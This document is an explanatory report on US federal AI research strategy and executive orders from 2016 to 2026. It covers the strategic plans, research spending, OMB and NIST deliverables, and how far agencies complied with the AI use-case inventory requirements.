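| 1. Long-term research | More work on continual learning, commonsense reasoning and methods other than machine learning | DARPA's AI Next campaign |
| 2. Working with people | The future of work | Weather forecasters who oversee AI storm predictions |
| 3. Ethics | "Trustworthy" AI, mainly through transparency and explanation | A fairness program run by NSF and Amazon |
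| 4. Safety and security | Attacks on AI, and safety at every stage of a system's life | Two IARPA programs on AI security |
| 5. Data | Privacy, bias and access to computing power | A veterans' dataset linking medical and genetic records |
| 6. Standards | Ways to measure trustworthiness | NIST's work on international AI standards |
| 7. Workforce | Training at every level, from schools to current workers | A new Energy Department fellowship track |
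| 8. Partnerships | The whole strategy | Joint funding by NSF and the Partnership on AI |

Strategy 3 put more emphasis on engineering in 2019 than in 2016. In the 2016 summary, the task force asked researchers both to understand AI's social effects and to design systems that fit society's goals. The 2019 summary mentions only building ethical, legal and social concerns into systems "through technical mechanisms". However, the writing team still wanted help from lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and it kept the broader 2016 text below the summary box.

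For Strategy 7, the 2016 task force mostly wanted studies of how many AI researchers the country needed. By 2019, the team updating the plan was confident enough of a shortage to recommend more training without waiting for those studies.

Strategy 8 describes four ways the government can partner with companies, universities or foreign funders: working together on a single project, jointly funding basic research, sharing facilities and training people. The Select Committee added the strategy because many respondents wanted agencies to work more closely with the private sector, which was spending far more on AI than before.

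This is somewhat at odds with the 2016 rationale, because research that a company will help pay for may not be research that industry would have neglected. Partnerships are easiest to justify for basic research that several companies could use but none would fund alone. In the fairness program, Amazon's money paid for research that the government wanted, but it also meant that a company that sells AI was helping to fund research on AI's faults.

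The 2019 plan repeats the 2016 plan's passage on long-term safety word for word. It adds nothing about self-improving systems, although its box on Strategy 4 calls for ways to contain AI systems and for safety methods that keep pace as the systems become more powerful. The agency programs in that box deal with self-driving vehicles, attacks on AI and military ethics. None of them covers the four safeguards or the long-term safety research that both plans request.

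The update also deliberately excludes regulation. The 2016 task force had likewise avoided setting policy, but its plan came out alongside a report that contained 23 policy recommendations. In 2019 the administration dealt with regulation separately, under Trump's February executive order.

### Did the plans change spending?

Neither plan set a research agenda, spending target or deadline for any agency. The National Science and Technology Council described the 2019 version as an "expectation" for federal research as a whole. If the plans had much influence on agencies, agency spending should reflect it.

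| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | Unclassified research on AI-related technologies |
| 2016 | $1.2 billion (early estimate) | Unclassified AI research |
| 2020, requested | $973.5 million | Nondefense AI research, as NITRD defines it |
| 2020, enacted | About $1.1 billion | Nondefense AI research, as NITRD defines it |
| 2021, requested | $1.5 billion | Nondefense AI research, as NITRD defines it |

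The 2015 figure is from the first research plan, the 2016 estimate is from the companion report, and the 2020 request is from AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). The 2021 request is from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*. NITRD put that request 34.4% above the enacted 2020 level, which implies that the 2020 level was about $1.1 billion.

The older and newer figures for AI research spending are not comparable, because NITRD redefined AI research for the 2020 budget request, which became its baseline. NITRD also warns against comparing its totals with anyone else's. In May 2018, OSTP reported that spending had grown by over 40% since 2015, which implies a total of more than $1.5 billion. The 2020 request was more than a third lower. The administration was promoting AI as a priority and is very unlikely to have wanted a cut that large, so most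 of the apparent drop must come from the change in definition.

Even under one definition, the total depends on judgment. NITRD counts research that is mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision, and adds the AI portions of work in other categories, such as robotics. These portions made up $590.5 million of the 2021 request, or 39%. An agency could report more AI research just by relabeling existing work.

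The rise between 2020 and 2021 is easier to interpret, but the 2020 figure is enacted spending and the 2021 figure is a request. Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* points out that Congress often sets research budgets without much regard to the president's request. For 2020, the enacted level was about 15% above Trump's request. The February 2019 order had also told agencies to prioritize AI in their budgets, so a later rise could be due more to the order than to the plan.

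Agencies spent $3.1 billion on nondefense AI research in 2023, according to NITRD, more than three times the 2020 request. By then Congress had passed the National AI Initiative Act and AI had become a major industry, and either could explain the increase. NITRD's tables break spending down by agency and type of computing research rather than by strategy, so they do not show how much went to ethics or safety.

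NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* is more useful on what agencies were doing. It sorts their AI programs under the eight strategies and describes what each agency contributed, but officials did much of this sorting after the fact. Strategy 8 dates only from June 2019, so most of the partnerships in the report cannot have been a response to it. The agencies were also describing their own work, so one would expect the report to present federal AI research as broad, valuable and productive. Although the report is good evidence that the plan matched what agencies were funding, it is poor evidence that the plan changed their funding.

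The National AI Research Institutes are more likely to be a real effect of the plan. In August 2020, NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced the first seven institutes, which were led by universities and would share about $140 million over five years. Their subjects included the foundations of machine learning, trustworthy AI for weather forecasting, and AI that works with students in classrooms, all of which fit the plan closely. The institutes were also new, so agencies could not have created them by relabeling old grants.

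Together, the first seven institutes would have cost about $28 million a year, less than 2% of the 2021 request. The program later grew, and NITRD reported $118.5 million for it in 2023 and $69 million in 2024.

The plans seem to have mostly given agencies a common way to describe their research. They also led NITRD to create a working group and a consistent way of counting. These results were useful, but much more limited than directing research funding.

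### The 2023 update and the missing replacement

The Biden administration asked for comments on the plan in February 2022 and published its own update in May 2023. The update kept the eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration in AI research.

On 29 April 2025, the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the plan and said the new version would cover the next three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released that July, also called for a new research plan.

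The replacement does not seem to have appeared. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan on 20 August 2026, probably meaning this one. Agencies do have other guidance from the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which covers research for national security, including AI, and from a separate memorandum that sets research budget priorities for 2028.

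The government has continued to fund AI without a new plan. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, even though total federal science funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

The working group that the 2016 task force suggested is still running and has 32 participating agencies. NITRD now calls it the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. The new name follows an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

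## What did the executive orders of 2019 and 2020 require, and was it done?

President Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term. Executive Order 13859, of 11 February 2019, launched the American AI Initiative and gave agencies tasks on research, data, standards, regulation and the workforce. Executive Order 13960, of 3 December 2020, covered the government's own uses of AI and required agencies to publish lists of those uses.

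Agencies did some of the required work on time, some more than a year late, and some not at all. For most of the tasks, outsiders cannot tell what happened because agencies did not have to publish proof.

### The American AI Initiative

*Executive Order 13859* (Trump, 2019) based the Initiative on five principles. Under these, the United States should make technological breakthroughs in AI, develop standards and remove barriers to testing and using AI, and train workers. It should also protect civil liberties and privacy so that people trust AI, and open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from adversaries.

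Six objectives followed, each with instructions:

- **Research:** agencies were to treat AI as a priority in their research budgets and report each year, through NITRD, which programs the priority covered and what they would spend.
- **Data and computing:** all agencies were to look for data and models they could open to outside researchers. Six large science and defense agencies were to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers.
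- **Barriers to use:** OMB was to tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI.
- **Standards:** NIST was to plan the government's part in developing technical standards.
- **Workforce:** agencies that fund education were to favor AI within their existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens.
- **Protection:** the national security adviser was to organize a plan to protect the US lead in AI from foreign rivals.

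Many of these instructions left agencies wide discretion. Agency heads had to "consider" AI a research priority, "as appropriate" to their missions, a requirement that seems hard to fail. The tasks that called for a specific product by a deadline are easier to check. Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for evidence of each of these tasks in late 2022, and most of the outcomes below come from their paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023).

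| Task | Responsible | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the public which federal data would help AI research | OMB | 12 May 2019 | About two months late |
| Recommend priorities for AI education | Select Committee | 12 May 2019 | No public confirmation |
| Update guidance on inventories of data and source code | OMB | 11 June 2019 | No public confirmation |
| Write a plan to protect the US lead | National security adviser | 11 June 2019 | Could be classified |
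| Publish a plan for technical standards | NIST | 10 August 2019 | One day early |
| Report on cloud computing for AI research | Select Committee | 10 August 2019 | About 16 months late |
| Issue a memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | 10 August 2019 | 15 months late |
| File plans for following that memorandum | Agencies that regulate AI | 17 May 2021 | Five of 41 posted by November 2022 |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The American AI Initiative* that the order included no new funding and gave departments few details on how to carry it out.

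The first criticism, the lack of new funding, applies to every executive order. Trump instead told agencies to give AI higher priority within their existing budgets, which meant taking money from other work. The administration did ask Congress for more AI research money for 2021, but other tasks, such as cleaning up datasets and reviewing regulations, also took staff time that agencies had to find themselves. The lack of detail was more avoidable, and it later caused confusion about which agencies the order covered.

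### OMB's memorandum on regulating AI

OMB had to issue its memorandum within 180 days, by 10 August 2019, after publishing a draft for comment. According to Broccolo, in *US Office of Management and Budget Issues a Memorandum*, the draft came out on 7 January 2020, 150 days after the deadline for the final version. OMB took comments until 13 March. It issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, 465 days after the deadline and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election.

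In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), OMB director Russell Vought gave agencies ten principles to consider when they deal with AI in the private sector: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness, transparency, safety and security, and coordination between agencies.

Most of the ten principles are ordinary good practice for any regulation, as Vought acknowledged. The memorandum's starting point is more distinctive. Agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, and should consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. They should compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. If the system lowers the overall risk, the rules should presumably allow it.

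Suppose an AI system misses 3% of tumors on scans and the doctors who now read the scans miss 5%. Under Vought's comparison, a regulator should lean toward approving the system, even though it will miss some tumors. That is sensible because banning it would leave more tumors undetected, but the averages can hide a problem if most of the system's misses fall on one group of patients. Vought also addressed this by telling agencies to consider who bears the costs and whether AI changes the type of error.

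Vought suggested milder options for agencies that found a new rule was not worth its cost: guidance for a particular industry, pilot programs with exemptions from existing rules, and voluntary standards and frameworks. He also told agencies that they could sometimes use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws.

Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the memorandum reasoned and its scope reasonable, but cited "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. The form for agencies' responses supports that concern. Agencies had to list their legal powers over AI, the information they collected about it, the AI applications they oversaw, the rules that held AI back, and any regulations they were planning. The form had no heading for harms that existing rules failed to cover, so an agency could complete it without considering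 whether people needed more protection.

The memorandum also covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do specialized tasks. That scope suited the technology most regulators were dealing with in 2020, but it fits less well now that one model can give medical advice, write software and screen job applicants.

### Few agencies filed plans

Agencies with regulatory powers had until 17 May 2021 to send OMB their plans and post them online. By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from only five of the 41 agencies they checked: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development.

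The five agencies' responses varied widely. HHS and the Department of Energy both count as having complied, but HHS listed 11 statutes that gave it some power over AI, more than 30 collections of information, ten regulatory barriers and four planned actions, while the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section.

The figure of 41 is an estimate, because nobody outside the White House knew which agencies had to file. The 2019 order required filings from "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers, and the Select Committee's co-chairs were to decide which agencies counted as implementing. The researchers asked a committee member for the list and got no answer.

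OSTP later told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 large civilian agencies in GAO's review, without announcing this to them. OSTP officials said that agencies with members on the Select Committee should have known, but some agencies told GAO that they did not know they had been designated. The confusion is understandable, because Justice, Transportation and HHS are among the 14 but had no standing seats under the committee's 2018 charter. The Environmental Protection Agency and USAID, which both posted plans, are not on the list.

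GAO considered seven of the 14 agencies required to file. By September 2023, more than two years after the deadline, Energy, HHS and Justice had done so, while Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation had not. Transportation is the most surprising of these, since its rules for self-driving cars had been the 2016 report's main example of how to regulate AI. The best estimate of compliance is therefore three agencies out of seven, which is poor but better than five out of 41. GAO recommended that OSTP tell agencies which of them were on the list. OSTP disagreed, and GAO had seen no progress by July 2024.

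### NIST's standards plan

NIST had the same 180 days as OMB and published its plan on 9 August 2019, a day early. It had asked for public comments in May, held a workshop with more than 400 people from government and industry, and taken comments on a draft. According to GAO, the plan identified nine areas where AI needed standards, including safety, performance testing, risk management and trustworthiness, and gave the government four recommendations for speeding up the work.

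NIST also consulted widely, so public consultation does not explain OMB's delay. NIST's job was easier in other ways. It already worked on standards, and its plan threatened nobody because it covered how the government should take part in voluntary standards work. OMB had to agree on its text with OSTP and two White House policy councils, on a subject where companies and civil rights groups wanted different things. The comparison suggests that an executive order works best when it gives one agency a defined task it already knows how to do.

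### Executive Order 13960 and the government's own AI

M-21-06 left out the government's own use of AI. Trump turned to that two weeks later. Trump (2020), in *Executive Order 13960*, told agencies to follow nine principles when they design, buy or use AI. Their AI must be:

1. lawful and respectful of the nation's values
2. purposeful, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
3. accurate, reliable and effective for the uses it was trained for
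4. safe, secure and resilient
5. understandable to experts and users, as appropriate
6. responsible and traceable, with clear human roles
7. regularly monitored, with a way to switch it off
8. transparent to Congress and the public
9. accountable, with safeguards that the agency audits

The order's nine principles go further than the 2016 report's advice to take "extra care" over fairness, because agencies "shall adhere" to them. But the order did not set a test for any of them, such as how accurate a system must be. OMB was supposed to provide such details in later guidance.

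The order has broad exclusions. It does not apply to the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, which had adopted their own principles earlier in 2020, or to AI in national security systems elsewhere in government. It also exempts independent regulatory agencies, AI research, and AI in common commercial products such as word processors and map software.

The order's most lasting invention was the use case inventory, an agency's list of the ways it uses AI. Trump laid out the process in steps:

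1. By 1 February 2021, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' heads of technology, publishes instructions.
2. Within 180 days of the instructions, and every year after that, each agency lists its current and planned uses of AI, leaving out classified and sensitive ones.
3. Within 60 days of finishing the list, the agency shares it with other agencies.
4. Within 120 days of finishing it, the agency publishes the list. By the same date, it plans how to bring each AI application into line with the order or retire it.
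5. Within 180 days of approving the plan, the agency tries to carry it out with the resources it has.

The fourth step, the plan, matters most because it would require an agency to fix or drop a system that broke the principles, while a list only shows people what the agency is doing.

Trump left office 48 days after signing the order, so nearly all of this fell to the Biden administration. The council issued its instructions in October 2021, about eight months late, and told agencies to post their inventories by March 2022. Under the original timetable, agencies would have finished their first inventories by the end of July 2021.

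Other tasks went worse. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had until 17 January 2021 to list the programs that rotate staff between agencies, so that the government could use them to spread AI expertise. According to GAO, it published the list in February 2024. OMB had until June 2021 to post a "roadmap" of the guidance it planned to write, but never produced one as such. GAO eventually accepted President Biden's October 2023 order on AI as the roadmap because it contained a schedule for OMB's guidance. This was generous, since Biden issued the order more than two years after the deadline.

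Trump ordered the General Services Administration to create an AI track in a fellowship program for technologists. The agency told GAO that the track had existed since March 2020, before he gave the order.

### How many agencies complied?

Lawrence and colleagues found 45 requirements in the two orders and the AI in Government Act, a December 2020 law on agencies' use of AI. They looked for public evidence that each had been met. Where a requirement was vague, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

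They confirmed that agencies had met about 27% of the 45 requirements and found that agencies had missed 16%. They could not determine whether agencies had met the other 58%. They confirmed 39% for the 2019 order and only 13% for the 2020 order. (The paper's summary table swaps the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented", which makes the 2019 order look like the greater failure.) The main finding is that the public could not check whether agencies had met most of the requirements, so these results do not show that agencies ignored 73% of them.

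The inventories are a cleaner test, because agencies had to publish them. The researchers searched each agency's website, the web address that the council had suggested, the government's AI website and the wider web. The result depends a good deal on which agencies one counts:

| Agencies counted | Total | With an inventory | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies and sub-agencies | 220 | 52 | 168 (76%) |
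| Parent agencies only | 78 | 17 | 61 (78%) |
| Large agencies and sub-agencies (over 400 staff) | 125 | 47 | 78 (62%) |
| Large parent agencies only | 37 | 16 | 21 (57%) |

Some of the agencies without an inventory probably had no AI to list, and the council's instructions did not specify whether they should report that. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because nearly half of the agencies that earlier research had found using AI had not published an inventory listing any. One of them, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, posted an inventory that reported no use cases, although the research had identified at least one.

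A year later, GAO reported a more favorable result. It reviewed 23 of the largest civilian agencies and had access to the inventories that agencies sent OMB, including entries withheld from the public. Twenty of the 23 had submitted an inventory, and together they listed 1,241 use cases. NASA had the most, at 390, followed by the Department of Commerce with 285. Agencies were already using about 200. Nearly half were only planned, and agencies had not given the status of many others.

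The two studies are compatible. GAO looked at bigger agencies, gave them more time and could see documents that the Stanford team could not. It was also less impressed by what was in the inventories. Fifteen of the 20 had gaps or errors:

- Nine agencies included research projects, which the order exempts. These made up 277 entries, or 22% of the total.
- The State Department had listed 15 systems that it later decided were not AI.
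- Four agencies listed some uses twice.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the stage of development of one use as "FDA approved", which was not one of the options. Its officials explained that none of the options fitted.

Some errors raised the count and others lowered it, so the true number of AI uses in 2022 could be higher or lower than 1,241. The errors also suggest that agencies were unsure what counted as AI, which is a problem for any rule that applies only to AI.

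GAO found that at least eight of the 20 agencies, including HHS, Homeland Security and the Treasury, had no plan to make their AI comply with the order or retire it. An agency could therefore publish its inventory on time without checking whether the systems in it met the nine principles.

Public records are good evidence of whether and when an agency posted a document, but much weaker evidence of what it did privately. For example, the Stanford study found no regulatory plan from the Justice Department, but GAO later gave the department credit for one. The department may have written the plan in the ten months between the two searches, or sent it to OMB without posting it. A posted document also proves little about the work behind it, as the Department of Energy's page of "None" shows. Neither study tested whether any agency's AI was accurate, fair or secure, as the 2020 order intended it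 to be.

### Which of these rules still apply?

Both of Trump's first-term AI orders still appear to be in force. His January 2025 order on AI (Federal Register, 2025) revokes only Biden's 2023 order by name.

The inventories no longer depend on an executive order, because Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022. The act directs OMB to require every agency outside the Department of Defense to keep an inventory for five years, until about the start of 2028. OMB must also consider the 2020 order's principles when it writes guidance on agencies' use of AI.

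The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue that guidance by September 2021. OMB published a draft in November 2023 and the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 (OMB, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024). Agencies therefore had to follow the nine principles for more than three years without a government-wide explanation of how to do so.

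M-24-10 lasted about a year. Trump ordered OMB to revise it in a January 2025 executive order, and OMB replaced it with M-25-21 that April. The new memorandum puts more weight on adopting AI quickly but keeps the annual inventories. It also goes well beyond the 2020 principles in its requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that strongly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Unless an agency has a waiver, it must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements.

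The inventories have also grown, with agencies publishing more than 1,700 use cases for 2024. That total is not directly comparable with GAO's count of 1,241 for 2022, which included hundreds of uses that agencies had not made public.
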